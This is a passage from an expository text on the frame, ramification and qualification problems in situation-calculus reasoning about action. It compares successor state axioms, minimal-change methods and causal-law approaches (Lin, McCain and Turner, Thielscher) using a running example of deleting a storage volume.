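Reiter thought this tolerance mattered for robots. In the online debate that followed Sandewall's *Position Statement for NRAC Panel on Ontologies for Actions and Change* (1997), he argued that planning programs avoided the frame problem only because they copied unchanged facts, as STRIPS does, and assumed complete information about the world. A robot with complete information would not need sensors. Reiter's own method works even when the modeller doesn't know all the facts in s0, but it still requires knowing everything that can cause a fact to change.

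### Indirect effects have to be on the list

A modeller can leave out a cause even when the model contains the information needed to find it. Bacchus and colleagues note that Reiter's basic method assumes there are no *state constraints*, which are formulas that must hold in every possible state. The storage system's two general facts, one about items on volumes and one about the site, are state constraints.

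Suppose the modeller writes effect axioms only for direct effects. None of them mentions Available(d), so the lists of causes for that fluent are empty and its successor state axiom is:

Available(d, do(a,s)) ≡ Available(d,s)

By this axiom, d stays available whatever anyone does, including deleting v1. But the constraint about items and volumes makes d unavailable after the deletion. If the modeller adds that constraint, the axioms contradict each other, and one can prove both that the site is up and that it is down. The contradiction arises because the modeller closed the list of causes without including one that the constraint implies.

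To use the basic method, then, the modeller has to work out the indirect effects by hand and enter them as if they were direct. If nothing in the model can make an unavailable item available again, the corrected axiom is:

Available(x, do(a,s)) ≡ Available(x,s) ∧ ¬∃v (a = delete(v) ∧ On(x,v,s))

In words, x is available afterwards if and only if it was available before and the action did not delete a volume that x was on. The modeller can now drop the constraint about items and volumes as a premise, because it holds in s0 and no action can break it. But someone had to trace the dependency to every fluent it affects, and would have to repeat this after adding an action such as deleting a whole group of volumes. Soutchanski calls the absence of hidden indirect effects "a strong assumption", but *A Closed-Form Solution to the Ramification Problem (Sometimes)* (McIlraith, 1997) showed that a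 program can do the tracing for a restricted class of constraints.

### The expired licence

Suppose that operators can start and stop the website, and that starting it requires d to be available. With the indirect effect of deletion entered by hand, the axiom for SiteUp is:

SiteUp(do(a,s)) ≡ a = start ∨ (SiteUp(s) ∧ a ≠ stop ∧ ¬∃v (a = delete(v) ∧ On(d,v,s)))

The web server also runs under a licence and shuts down when the licence expires. In the situation calculus every change results from a named action, so the expiry has to be modelled as an action, expire, although no person performs it. The modeller included expire because it changes another fluent, Licensed, but forgot that it also takes the site down.

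If we put expire in the place of a, the axiom shrinks. Expiry is not starting or stopping the site, and it is not the deletion of a volume. All that remains is:

SiteUp(do(expire, s0)) ≡ SiteUp(s0)

The site is up in s0, so we have proved that it will still be up after the licence expires. In reality it will be down, even though every step of the proof is valid.

Nobody could have proved this without the completeness assumption. The effect axioms alone imply nothing about SiteUp after expire, so an attempt to prove that the site stays up would have failed, and the failure might have led someone to ask about the licence. The closure axioms turned a gap in the modeller's knowledge into a claim that expiry does not affect the site. Unlike the error with the state constraint, this one produces no contradiction that would reveal it, because no other axiom connects the licence with the site.

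The model can also lack an action entirely. If it has no action called expire, a reviewer who asks whether the site will be up after a night of waiting will still get a proof that it will. Brachman and Levesque (2005) list this among the limitations of the basic situation calculus, which covers only known actions and excludes hidden outside actions and unnamed events. Schubert calls the assumption that we know all the relevant actions *action closure*, and treats it separately from explanation closure. This assumption is part of the situation calculus's notation, because do(wait, s0) is the situation in which only waiting has happened since s0.

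Default reasoning leads to the same mistake, because without a rule connecting expiry to the site, the frame default also implies that the site stays up. McIlraith proved that, when there are no ramifications, a suitable form of circumscription yields exactly Reiter's successor state axioms. So Reiter's method still relies on a default of sorts, but the modeller applies it only once, when closing the list of causes, and everything after that is ordinary deduction.

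When somebody notices that the site is down, a default reasoner withdraws the forecast. With successor state axioms, the observation contradicts the theory, and somebody has to decide what to give up. In the debate that Sandewall edited, Mikhail Soutchanski took such a mismatch to mean only that some outside action had changed the fluent without the robot's knowledge. That is sensible if the axioms are right, but in this case the operators would look for whoever stopped the server, when the cause is an event already in the model.

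Klassen, McIlraith and Levesque, in *Changing Beliefs about Domain Dynamics in the Situation Calculus*, let an agent revise its beliefs about the axioms instead. Their agent starts out believing that it will be holding anything it tries to pick up. After failing once with a cup, it attributes the failure to a one-off event. After a second failure it believes that it can't pick up that cup, and after failing with another object it believes that it can't pick up slippery things. To allow this, Klassen and colleagues write possible exceptions into the successor state axioms in advance and rank them by plausibility. They acknowledge that whoever writes the axioms must anticipate the exceptions. Such an agent could learn from an outage that licences matter, but only if its axiom for SiteUp already included a suitable exception.

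### How much closure is reasonable?

Schubert argues that writing a complete list of causes requires only practical certainty, not omniscience, and that people often have such certainty about a small place over a short time. Someone who has been in a room all afternoon knows whether anybody painted the walls. A planner can also help make the list complete, for instance by being the only agent present or by ensuring that others will not interfere. An operator who locks everyone else out of the storage system for ten minutes has good reason to believe that a short list of causes is complete. A licence could still expire during that time, but the operator can check its expiry date.

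Schubert nevertheless thought that Reiter's version of the assumption fails in realistically complex domains. A robot that goes to x ends up next to x, but it may also end up next to x by going to y. Whether it does may depend on details of its route that the model leaves out. The modeller therefore can't assume that the robot comes to be next to x only by going to x, but can safely write a weaker closure axiom, that the robot comes to be next to x only if it goes to x or to something near x. For this reason, Schubert kept effect axioms and closure axioms separate. When the robot goes to something near x, neither kind of axiom determines whether it ends up next to x.

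The same separation would help with the licence. A modeller who suspects that expiry could matter, but does not know what it does, can leave it out of the effect axioms and put it in the closure axiom:

SiteUp(s) ∧ ¬SiteUp(do(a,s)) → a = stop ∨ a = expire ∨ ∃v (a = delete(v) ∧ On(d,v,s))

We can then still prove that the site stays up during a wait, but its status after expire is unknown, which is better than proving something false. However, SiteUp no longer has a single "if and only if" statement, so simple regression no longer works for that fluent. The modeller also still has to think of licences in advance.

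### "More-or-less solved"

In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on the frame problem, the computer scientist Murray Shanahan judges the technical problem "more-or-less solved". That seems right for the problem of stating non-effects concisely in logic. Successor state axioms solve it in classical logic, and the frame default solves it in logic programs. Both have also been useful outside textbook examples. The Space Shuttle program used the frame default, and Reiter's group built the programming language GOLOG on successor state axioms. Bacchus and colleagues report that a mail-delivery program written in GOLOG ran on two robot platforms.

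Shanahan adds that a full solution must also work with simultaneous actions, uncertain outcomes, continuous change and indirect effects. Reiter's basic method covers none of these, which is why Soutchanski describes it as solving the frame problem only "sometimes". Many extensions exist. Bacchus and colleagues, for example, handle uncertain outcomes with an action advance(x,y), where x is the distance a robot tries to move and y, which it does not choose, is the distance it actually moves. An ordinary successor state axiom then determines its new position from y. By 1997 Reiter could list concurrency, continuous time and sensing among the things his approach handled, though he still called his solution to the frame problem "perhaps not completely general".

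Patrick Hayes, who had introduced the frame problem with McCarthy, doubted in the same debate that there had ever been a general problem. He considered it an artefact of the situation calculus, and asked why it had not become a central difficulty in work on natural language or industrial planning. Shanahan replied that it seems to arise in any logical formalism that describes the effects of actions, including ones that treat time quite differently. Reiter's point about copying answers Hayes's question for planning, at least, because a program that has a full list of facts can leave most of them unchanged. Schubert had shown that explanation closure justifies this copying as a valid deduction, given a complete list of causes.

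That condition also limits Shanahan's verdict. Once the modeller has supplied a vocabulary and a set of causes, the technical solutions can be used to derive what an action leaves unchanged with little extra work. They don't include a way to check whether the modeller has found all the causes.

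## Indirect effects derived from constraints

Jeffrey Finger named the ramification problem in his 1987 Stanford doctoral thesis, *Exploiting Constraints in Design Synthesis*. Ginsberg and Smith explain the difficulty in *Reasoning About Action II*. Nobody can reasonably write down everything that changes when an agent acts. Reiter's basic method requires a complete list of these changes.

According to Ginsberg and Smith, the number of possible indirect effects can grow exponentially with the complexity of the domain. Thielscher notes in *Computing Ramifications by Postprocessing* that, in the worst case, one new dependency could force a modeller to rewrite every action description.

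State constraints avoid this because they don't mention actions. If a payroll program starts to use the database d, the modeller can add the single constraint that payroll runs only if d is available. This constraint applies to deletion, corruption and any other way of losing d, including ways that somebody adds to the model later. *Compiling Causal Theories to Successor State Axioms and STRIPS-Like Systems* (2011) mentions another advantage: if the effects derived from the constraints match what people expect, the modeller has probably described the domain correctly. It remains to explain how to derive a change from a formula that only describes states.

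### The nearest possible world

Ginsberg and Smith made the first general proposal in 1988. The result of an action, they suggested, is the nearest possible world in which its direct effects hold. They took the notion of a nearest world from the philosopher David Lewis, who had used it to analyse statements about what would have happened if things had been different. Their procedure has three steps:

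1. List the facts that are true before the action, and mark the constraints as protected.
2. Add the action's direct effects.
3. If the list is now inconsistent, remove unprotected facts until it is consistent, but remove no more than necessary.

"No more than necessary" means that putting back any of the removed facts would make the list inconsistent again.

In one example, a television stands in a bookcase, and anything on the table hides a portrait. When a robot moves the television to the table, the method removes the fact that the television is in the bookcase, because an object can be in only one place at a time. It also removes the fact that the portrait is visible. The description of moving doesn't mention portraits, so the method has derived this second change as an indirect effect.

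The same room has two ventilation ducts in the floor, with a plant standing on the second. If both ducts are blocked, the room becomes stuffy. Now the robot puts the television on the first duct. The list includes the facts that the room is not stuffy and that the plant is on the second duct, and these can't both remain true. Either the room becomes stuffy or the plant leaves its duct, perhaps because the air pushes it off. Both worlds are equally near. Ginsberg and Smith keep only the facts that the two worlds share, which leaves open where the plant is and whether the room is stuffy.

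### Aunt Agatha's living room

Winslett (1988), in *Reasoning About Action Using a Possible Models Approach*, objected that this method confuses the world with a description of it. In her example, Aunt Agatha is in the kitchen and sends her robot Tyro to move things in her living room, which contains two ducts, a television, a bird cage, a newspaper and a magazine.

Suppose the newspaper is on duct 2, everything else is on the floor, and Tyro puts the television on duct 1. If the list of facts includes "the room is not stuffy", there are two nearest worlds, as there were with the plant. Without that sentence, there is only one, in which the newspaper stays and the room becomes stuffy. The sentence is redundant, because it follows from the positions of the objects, yet whether the newspaper might fly off the duct depends on whether the list includes it.

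The method can also lead to a false conclusion. Agatha asks Tyro to put the television on either duct, then decides on duct 1, and finally asks him to take it off duct 1. The sentence "the television is on duct 1 or duct 2" is still on the list from the first request because nothing has contradicted it. Together with "the television is not on duct 1", it implies that the television is on duct 2, though it could be on the floor.

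Sharafi and Shahbazi's 2026 method still behaves this way, and they state that it differs from Winslett's in this respect. If the known facts include "P or Q" and an action makes P false, the updated facts imply Q. Suppose the storage system's records show only that the backup b is on v1 or v2, and an operator clears b from v1. The rule implies that b is on v2, but if b was on v1, there is now no backup anywhere.

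Winslett therefore compares states instead of lists of sentences. For each state the world might be in before the action, she looks for states S′ that meet two conditions:

- The direct effects and all the constraints are true in S′.
- No other state that satisfies the first condition differs from the old state on fewer fluents. "Fewer" means a proper subset, as it did when circumscription compared sets of abnormalities.

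Redundant sentences no longer matter, because adding one does not change which states are possible. Old disjunctions do no harm either.

The method still allows too many results. Suppose the television is on duct 1, the bird cage is on duct 2, and the newspaper and the magazine are on the floor. Both ducts are blocked and the room is stuffy. Tyro moves the television to the floor. One would expect duct 1 to be open and the room to no longer be stuffy, but Winslett's definition gives six possible results.

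| Result | On duct 1 | On duct 2 | Room |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing | bird cage | not stuffy |
| 2 | newspaper | bird cage | stuffy |
| 3 | magazine | bird cage | stuffy |
| 4 | bird cage | magazine | stuffy |
| 5 | bird cage | newspaper | stuffy |
| 6 | bird cage | nothing | not stuffy |

In the expected result, duct 1 stops being blocked and the room stops being stuffy. If the newspaper flies onto duct 1, neither change happens, but the newspaper's location changes. Neither set of changes contains the other, so both results are minimal. Similar comparisons show that the other four results are also minimal.

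Winslett did not regard the flying newspaper as absurd. If the ducts ventilate the room by strong suction, uncovering one might pull a newspaper onto it, and the constraints don't specify how the ducts work. To exclude this result, she ranks the fluents. If we minimise changes of location first and changes in blockage and stuffiness second, only the first result is left. However, someone has to know the room to supply this ranking. The same ranking would also rule out the result in the earlier example where the newspaper is blown off duct 2, which Winslett considered reasonable.

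### Four outcomes of one deletion

The storage system has the same trouble without any flying objects. Its two constraints are:

- On(x,v) ∧ Available(x) → Exists(v)
- SiteUp → Available(d)

The direct effect of delete(v1) is that Exists(v1) becomes false. To find the nearest worlds, Ginsberg and Smith look for every way of proving, from the old facts and the constraints, that the direct effect is false. They then remove at least one premise from each proof. There are four ways to prove that v1 still exists:

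1. Exists(v1) is on the list of old facts.
2. d is on v1 and available.
3. d is on v1 and the site is up, which requires d to be available.
4. b is on v1 and available.

Removing Exists(v1) breaks the first proof. To break the second and third, we can remove either On(d,v1) alone or both Available(d) and SiteUp. To break the fourth, we can remove either On(b,v1) or Available(b). Two choices for d and two for b give four outcomes, all minimal. Winslett's definition gives the same four.

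| Outcome | On(d,v1) | Available(d) | SiteUp | On(b,v1) | Available(b) | Fluents changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both items lost | true | false | false | true | false | 4 |
| Only d lost | true | false | false | false | true | 4 |
| Only b lost | false | true | true | true | false | 3 |
| Neither lost | false | true | true | false | true | 3 |

(The last column includes Exists(v1), which is false in every outcome.)

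Only the first row is right. In the others, at least one item leaves v1 at the moment of the deletion, although nobody moved it. Each additional item on the volume doubles the number of outcomes, so ten items would give 1,024 outcomes, only one of which is right.

Counting changes would again favour the wrong outcomes, those in which d is no longer on v1 and the site stays up. Keeping only what all four outcomes share, as Ginsberg and Smith do, is safer, but here that leaves only v1's disappearance, which the operator already knew about. The status of the database, the backup and the site would all be "unknown".

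The problem comes from trying to derive a prediction from the first constraint, which rules out an item being on a volume and available while the volume does not exist. We can rewrite this constraint as "if v does not exist and x is on v, then x is unavailable", or as "if v does not exist and x is available, then x is not on v". In classical logic these are the same formula. The first version describes what a deletion does, while the second helps us draw conclusions from observations. For example, an operator who finds v1 gone and d still readable can infer that d was somewhere else. Thielscher, in *Reasoning About Actions*, describes this as a gap between the evidential knowledge that constraints provide and causal knowledge, which they don't.

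Vladimir Lifschitz introduced a simpler example in 1990, a circuit in which a light is on exactly when two switches are in the same position. The first switch is down, the second is up, and the light is off. Someone flips the first switch up. McCain and Turner show in *A Causal Theory of Ramifications and Qualifications* that minimal change allows two results. Either the light comes on, or the second switch moves down and the light stays off. Each result involves one change besides the flip. Thielscher says that no syntactic criterion can pick the right one, since the light and the switches play the same role in the formula. Solving the problem therefore requires additional information.

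Lifschitz added it by dividing the fluents into two groups. He put the switches "in the frame", so they keep their positions by default, and left the light out. We could do the same for the storage system by ranking assigned places above everything else, as Winslett did with locations. On(d,v1) and On(b,v1) would then stay true, and only the first row of the table would be left.

But a ranking that works for one action can fail for another. Suppose that the operators restart the website after the deletion, and that the modeller has not specified that starting it requires d. The direct effect is that SiteUp becomes true. The second constraint then requires d to be available, and the first requires either that v1 exists again or that d is no longer on it. Since assigned places now have priority, d stays on v1. The ranking therefore implies that starting the website brings back the deleted volume,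 with the database on it. McCain and Turner give a similar example with the constraint that anyone who walks is alive. Under minimal change, an action that makes a dead person walk also brings that person back to life.

### When a constraint blocks the action

The sensible prediction is that the attempt to start the website will fail. The constraint acts as a hidden precondition, so we use it to infer that the action can't succeed rather than to work out what else changes.

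Unix, a family of operating systems, has a command for each of these readings. A file can be in a directory only if the directory exists. The command `rm -r` deletes a directory together with its contents, while `rmdir` deletes a directory only if it is empty. The constraint holds after either command, so knowing it is not enough to predict whether an attempt to delete a non-empty directory will destroy the files or do nothing.

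Ginsberg and Smith noticed this ambiguity in McCarthy's example of a potato in a car's tailpipe. An engine can't run with a blocked exhaust, so turning the key might do nothing, or it might blow the potato out. They remark that a potato in an exhaust nozzle would surely not stop the space shuttle from taking off, but the constraint does not distinguish the two cases.

Their remedy, first published in *Possible Worlds and the Qualification Problem*, attaches to each action the constraints that can block it. To predict an action's result, we first work out what it changes while ignoring those constraints. Then we check whether they hold in the resulting state. If they do, the action succeeds; otherwise it fails and nothing changes.

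For `rmdir`, the blocking set contains the constraint about files and directories. We first work out the result of removing the directory without applying this constraint. Any files it contained are then assigned to a directory that no longer exists, which violates the constraint, so the command fails. If the directory was empty, the command succeeds. For `rm -r`, the blocking set is empty, so the constraint applies from the start, and removing a non-empty directory must change something else too. As with v1, what else changes is still undetermined, because the files could in principle have moved elsewhere instead of being deleted.

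The check comes after the other changes because those changes can clear an obstacle. Ginsberg and Smith imagine two blocks, A and B, with a rod fixed between them, and a robot that moves A to the spot where B is standing. The rod pushes B along, so the spot is free by the time A arrives. If a third block stands where B has to go, the move fails. A modeller who listed obstacles in advance would need a rule for blocks in the way, an exception for connected blocks, and an exception to that exception for connected blocks that something else obstructs. With a blocking set, the modeller needs only the constraint that two blocks can't be in the same place. Checking it takes essentially no extra time when the action succeeds.

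*State Constraints Revisited* (Lin and Reiter, 1994) distinguishes *ramification constraints*, which yield indirect effects, from *qualification constraints*, which yield preconditions. In McCain and Turner's simplified version of an example from the paper, an emperor has decreed that at most one of two blocks may be yellow. The second block is yellow, and someone wants to paint the first one yellow. If the decree is a ramification constraint, painting the first block yellow changes the colour of the second. If it is a qualification constraint, nobody can paint the first block yellow while the second is yellow.

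Regression can derive such a precondition. The decree must hold after the first block is painted yellow, so the second block must not be yellow at that point. Painting one block does not affect the other, so the second must not be yellow beforehand either. This is the precondition for painting the first block yellow, and nobody had to write it into the description of painting.

Sorting constraints once and for all does not work for the two Unix commands, however, because the same constraint produces indirect effects under `rm -r` but blocks `rmdir`. Likewise, in the storage system, the constraint that the site needs d produces an indirect effect when somebody deletes v1, but blocks a later attempt to start the site. Ginsberg and Smith allow more flexibility by giving each action its own set of constraints, but they admit that even this may not be enough. If the ventilation can blow light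 objects away, the constraint about stuffiness blocks placing a light object on the last free duct but not a heavy one, so the set depends on the object as well as the action.

A constraint can prevent an action and also have effects. Vo and Foo (2011), in *Reasoning about Action*, discuss an example by Patrick Doherty and Jonas Kvarnström about boarding a plane. The only listed preconditions for boarding are having a ticket and being at the gate, and a passenger meets both. But the passenger put a gun in a pocket at home, and the gun is now at the airport as a ramification of travelling. The rule against guns on planes prevents the passenger from boarding and leads to an arrest. The arrest is a problem for the principle that a prevented action changes nothing. Ginsberg and Smith concede that a constraint doesn't specify what happens when someone attempts an action it prevents. For example,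 a moving block that meets an obstacle may stop, push the obstacle aside or damage it.

When an action's effects break a rule such as "nothing is both A and B", Sharafi and Shahbazi point out that replacing the old fact and refusing the action are both compatible with the rule. They call the choice between the two a domain policy that the rules cannot supply, and leave it to the modeller. This seems right. For example, whether a storage system should refuse to delete a volume that holds a live database is a decision for its designers.

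### The qualification problem

Constraints account for only some of the reasons why an action may fail. McCarthy and Hayes listed seven others that could spoil their telephone call:

1. Someone has torn the page out of the phone book.
2. The caller is blind.
3. Someone has deliberately inked out the number.
4. The telephone company has printed it incorrectly.
5. The friend got a telephone only recently.
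6. The telephone system is out of order.
7. Something has suddenly incapacitated the friend.

A modeller could add a condition to exclude each of these, but more are easy to think of. McCarthy and Hayes called the difficulty "the impossibility of naming every conceivable thing that may go wrong". In 1977 McCarthy named it the qualification problem, using the example of a boat that can cross a river only if, among other things, no passing hawk drops a cow turd into its exhaust stack.

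Vo and Foo point out that Lin and Reiter's treatment of constraints solves only a special case. A constraint can yield a precondition that the modeller forgot, but only if the modeller has written down the constraint. Ginsberg and Smith divide the full problem into three difficulties. The language of the model may be unable to express some obstacles, there may be too many obstacles to write down, and there may be too many to check before every action. They say that their method addresses only the last two. An operator whose model has no fluent for network failures faces the first difficulty, which neither blocking sets nor qualification constraints can solve.

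The usual treatment is a default, as with McCarthy and Hayes's operator "normally". Later versions introduce a predicate Disabled, which covers every obstacle at once:

Pre(a,s) ∧ ¬Disabled(a,s) → Effects(a, do(a,s))

If the listed preconditions of action a are true in situation s and nothing disables a, then its effects hold afterwards. By default, we assume that nothing disables it. We write separate rules for known obstacles, such as Locked(v,s) → Disabled(delete(v),s). An operator who has no information about locks can then predict that delete(v1) will succeed without proving that v1 is unlocked, that the network is up and so on. McCarthy suspected that the frame problem might be a special case of this qualification problem, since we also expect facts to persist, with exceptions that nobody can list in full.

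One drawback of the default is that a prediction based on it is no longer proved, so the reasoner must be ready to withdraw it. Vo and Foo argue that the qualification problem therefore needs nonmonotonic reasoning, and that monotonic solutions to the frame problem, including Reiter's, avoid that problem by assuming that actions always succeed.

Known obstacles can also require many rules. Ginsberg and Smith consider n separate blocks, none of which can move to a place that another occupies. Each block has n − 1 forbidden destinations, which makes 90 disabled moves for ten blocks and 9,900 for a hundred. If some of the blocks are connected, the rules must also cover indirect effects, as with the rod.

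Minimising disabled actions can produce the same kind of tie as the Yale shooting problem. Suppose an operator locks v1 and a colleague then tries to delete it. We expect the lock to work and the deletion to be disabled. But in another model, something unknown disables the locking, v1 stays unlocked and the deletion succeeds. Each model has one disabled action, so minimisation does not establish whether v1 survives. Vo and Foo report that McCarthy's solution by circumscription had this flaw, and that Michael Thielscher later avoided the unwanted models with a version in default logic.

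Vo and Foo also object that a predicate like Disabled applies to an action as a whole. If someone fires a loaded gun at a person in a bulletproof jacket, the person survives, but the shot is still loud and the gun is still empty afterwards. Treating the jacket as disabling the shooting would wrongly imply that the shot made no noise. They therefore attach a separate assumption of success to each effect. Deleting a volume can also fail in part, for example if users lose access to it but the company still pays for the disk space.

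For someone approving a plan, the default that actions succeed is most dangerous when a later step is safe only if an earlier one worked. Suppose the plan is to move d and b to another volume, v2, and then delete v1. By default the move succeeds, so the deletion is predicted to harm nothing. But if v2 is full and the move fails, d and b are still on v1 when it is deleted. The operators can prevent this without foreseeing why the move might fail, by checking that d and b are on v2 before they delete v1.

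## Indirect effects derived from causal laws

In 1995, Fangzhen Lin, McCain and Turner, and Michael Thielscher independently proposed much the same remedy for the unwanted outcomes of minimal change. Earlier methods had counted a change as an indirect effect whenever the direct effects and the constraints implied it. The new proposals also required the action to cause the change. To check this, a program needs *causal laws*, which are rules specifying that one condition brings about another, and not the reverse.

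McCain (1997), in *Causality in Commonsense Reasoning about Actions*, explains the difference with a switch and a light. Suppose the closed switch causes the light to be on. It follows that a person can turn on the light by closing the switch, but not that a person can open the switch by turning off the light. The constraint that the light is on whenever the switch is closed supports neither conclusion, because it would also hold if the light controlled the switch or if something else controlled both.

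### Lin's suitcase

Lin's example, from *Embracing Causality in Specifying the Indirect Effects of Actions* (1995), is a suitcase with two latches and a spring that opens it when both latches are up. At the start, latch L1 is down, L2 is up and the suitcase is closed. Someone then flips L1 up. With only the constraint Up(L1) ∧ Up(L2) → Open, minimal change allows either the suitcase to open or L2 to drop and the suitcase to stay closed.

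Lin added a predicate, Caused(p,v,s), which means that something causes fluent p to have the truth value v in situation s. The law for the suitcase becomes:

Up(L1,s) ∧ Up(L2,s) → Caused(Open, true, s)

If something causes a fluent to have a value, the fluent has that value; otherwise, it keeps its old one. Lin uses circumscription to assume there are no causes beyond those that the laws and action descriptions require.

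Flipping L1 causes L1 to be up. No law or action description provides a cause for L2 to go down, so L2 stays up. Both latches are now up, which causes the suitcase to open.

The law is an ordinary implication, so we can still reason backwards with it. If nothing causes the suitcase to be open, at least one latch is down. But this conclusion doesn't provide a cause for a latch to move, and without a cause L2 stays where it was.

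Pushing L1 down again does not close the suitcase, because no law makes it close. Similarly, in the storage system, the law that deleting a volume makes its contents unavailable does not imply that creating an empty volume called v1 would restore the database.

McCain points out that a modeller can write such laws without fully knowing what causes what. Suppose one switch controls two lights, A and B. The law "if A is on, then something causes B to be on" is true because the switch causes B to be on whenever A is on, even though A has no influence on B. McCain argues that this weaker knowledge is enough for prediction and planning, but not for explanation, because it would allow someone to explain why B is on by saying that A is on. It is also fragile, since the law becomes false if the modeller adds an action that lights A from a battery.

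### McCain and Turner's definition

McCain and Turner write a causal law as φ ⇒ ψ. From φ we may infer ψ, but from ¬ψ we may not infer ¬φ. The storage system needs two laws:

- On(x,v) ∧ ¬Exists(v) ⇒ ¬Available(x)
- ¬Available(d) ⇒ ¬SiteUp

A *literal* is a fluent or its negation, so we can write a state as a set of literals, one for each fluent. Let s be the state before the action and E the action's direct effects. A state s′ is a possible next state if:

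s′ = the set of literals that follow from (s ∩ s′) ∪ E by the causal laws and ordinary logic

Here s ∩ s′ is the set of facts that persist, those true both before and after the action. Since s′ is on both sides, the equation tests a candidate for the next state rather than constructing one. We keep what the candidate shares with the old state, add the direct effects and derive everything we can. If we can't derive some literal in the candidate, the candidate contains a change that nothing causes. If we derive a contradiction, it leaves out a change that the laws bring about.

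McCain and Turner proved that the same equation gives exactly Winslett's outcomes when ordinary constraints replace the causal laws, so the direction of the laws is the only thing they added. They also proved that directing the constraints can remove outcomes but never add any. For delete(v1), we therefore only have to test the four outcomes of minimal change. The direct effect in each case is ¬Exists(v1).

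| Candidate | Facts that persist | Literals we can't derive |
|---|---|---|
| Both items lost | On(d,v1), On(b,v1) | none |
| Only d lost | On(d,v1), Available(b) | ¬On(b,v1) |
| Only b lost | On(b,v1), Available(d), SiteUp | ¬On(d,v1) |
| Neither lost | Available(d), Available(b), SiteUp | ¬On(d,v1), ¬On(b,v1) |

In the candidate where both items are lost, the first law gives ¬Available(d) and ¬Available(b), and the second gives ¬SiteUp. These effects, the direct effect and the persisting facts make up the whole candidate. In each of the other three candidates, at least one item leaves v1. Deriving this would require running the first law backwards, from the item's being available to its being somewhere else, and causal laws work in only one direction. Those three candidates are therefore ruled out, which leaves the expected forecast. A volume with ten items would also have one outcome instead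 of 1,024.

The definition also covers an attempt to start the website after the deletion. The direct effect is SiteUp. If d stays unavailable in the candidate, the second law gives ¬SiteUp, which contradicts the direct effect. If d is available, nothing has caused it to become so. No candidate passes, so the action is impossible. In general, McCain and Turner hold that nobody can perform an action that implies a change it does not cause. Their theory therefore no longer predicts that making a dead person walk brings the person back to life.

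The indirect effects derived depend on how the modeller writes the law. The next table shows four ways to express the constraint that an item on a volume is available only if the volume exists. All four guarantee that the constraint holds after the deletion.

| Causal law | Result of delete(v1) |
|---|---|
| True ⇒ ¬(On(x,v) ∧ Available(x) ∧ ¬Exists(v)) | the four outcomes of minimal change |
| On(x,v) ∧ ¬Exists(v) ⇒ ¬Available(x) | both items lost |
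| Available(x) ∧ ¬Exists(v) ⇒ ¬On(x,v) | both items leave v1 and stay available |
| On(x,v) ∧ Available(x) ∧ ¬Exists(v) ⇒ False | none, so the deletion is impossible |

McCain and Turner use the form with "True" to write constraints that only produce indirect effects, and the form with "False" to write constraints that only block actions. The law by which items leave the volume would be correct for a storage system that automatically moves data off a volume before removing it. The law ending in "False" would be correct for a system that prevents a volume from being deleted while it is in use.

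The constraint lets an operator who knows that d is readable infer that it is somewhere other than v1, but a causal law of this kind alone does not. McCain and Turner regarded this as a defect and went on to define a stronger conditional that implies the constraint but still does not allow causation in the reverse direction.

### Applying one effect after another

Thielscher (1997), in *Ramification and Causality*, computes the next state instead of testing guesses. A *causal relationship* has the form "ε causes ρ if Φ". It applies when ε is among the changes so far, Φ is true and ρ is not yet true. Applying it makes ρ true and adds ρ to the list of changes. The storage system has two such relationships:

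- ¬Exists(v) causes ¬Available(x) if On(x,v)
- ¬Available(d) causes ¬SiteUp

To forecast delete(v1), we first make only the direct change, which gives an impossible intermediate state with two readable items on a missing volume. Then we repair it:

1. The loss of v1 makes d unavailable, because d is on v1.
2. The loss of d takes the site down.
3. The loss of v1 makes b unavailable, because b is on v1.

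The state now satisfies both constraints, so it is a possible result. We could have dealt with b first, since Thielscher proved that applying the same relationships in a different order leads to the same state. If no sequence of relationships leads to a state that satisfies the constraints, the action is impossible.

The list of changes is necessary because the same intermediate state can need different repairs. Suppose a spring connects two switches so that they can't both stay closed, and closing one makes the other spring open. Whichever switch is closed second, the intermediate state has both closed, so only the list shows which one has just moved and which should open.

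Thielscher's method generates the relationships from the constraints and *influence information*, a list of which fluents can directly affect which others, so a modeller does not have to write them by hand. For the storage system, the list would show that a volume's existence can affect an item's availability, and that the availability of d can affect the site. The constraint about items and volumes connects three fluents, so it could give rise to six relationships, each with one fluent as the cause and another as the effect. The constraint about the site could give rise to two. Only one relationship from each constraint matches the influence information and is kept.

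Deriving indirect effects from causal relationships can take far fewer rules than listing every effect. Suppose one switch is part of n circuits, each with a second switch and a light of its own. Listing every effect of flipping the shared switch takes 2ⁿ⁺¹ rules, while Thielscher's method needs only 4n causal relationships. For ten circuits, that is 40 instead of 2,048. The number of relationships can still grow exponentially if single constraints connect many fluents, but in large systems they usually connect only a few.

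Influence information is also more flexible than the older method of ranking fluents by how readily they change. In one of Thielscher's circuits, a relay can pull a switch open. The switch should stay as it is when someone moves a neighbouring switch, but it should move when the relay comes on. No single rank for the switch produces both results, whereas a list of influences can include the relay's effect on the switch and leave out the neighbour's.

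The same point applies when an operator tries to move d to a volume v2 that does not exist. McCain and Turner's law predicts that the move succeeds and destroys the database, because d is then on a missing volume and becomes unavailable. Under Thielscher's relationship, only the loss of a volume can make an item unavailable. Since v2 was already missing, the relationship does not apply, the constraint stays violated and the move is impossible. Thielscher's example is a turkey on a trapdoor. Opening the trapdoor kills the turkey, but nobody can lure a live turkey onto an open trapdoor.

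Even causal relationships aren't enough to distinguish `rm -r` from `rmdir`, because the two commands have the same direct effect. The modeller has to give `rmdir` an explicit precondition that the directory is empty.

### A flash of light

Every next state that satisfies McCain and Turner's definition is also one that Thielscher's method can reach, provided that no law has an "or" in its conclusion. The reverse is false. Another of Thielscher's circuits shows why:

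- A light is on exactly when switches 1 and 2 are closed.
- A relay is active exactly when switches 1 and 3 are closed.
- When the relay is active, it pulls switch 2 open.
- A detector comes on when the light does, and then stays on.

At the start, switch 1 is open, switches 2 and 3 are closed, and everything else is off. Someone closes switch 1. The relay becomes active and opens switch 2, so the light is off at the end. But the light may have come on briefly before switch 2 opened. If so, the detector is on at the end.

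With causal relationships we can derive both results. Applying the relay's relationships first leaves the detector off. If the light instead comes on and triggers the detector before the relay opens switch 2 and turns the light off, the detector ends up on. McCain and Turner's definition gives only the result with the detector off, because the light is off both before and after the action, so nothing in either state can trigger the detector. Any policy of minimal change also rules out the result with the detector on, because that result includes one more change than the other.

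The same can happen to a website. Suppose a monitoring program emails all customers as soon as database d is unavailable, and a few seconds later an automatic system restores d from a copy elsewhere. The database is available before and after, but the customers have received the email. A forecast that compares only the beginning and the end would miss the email.

### Instantaneous and delayed effects

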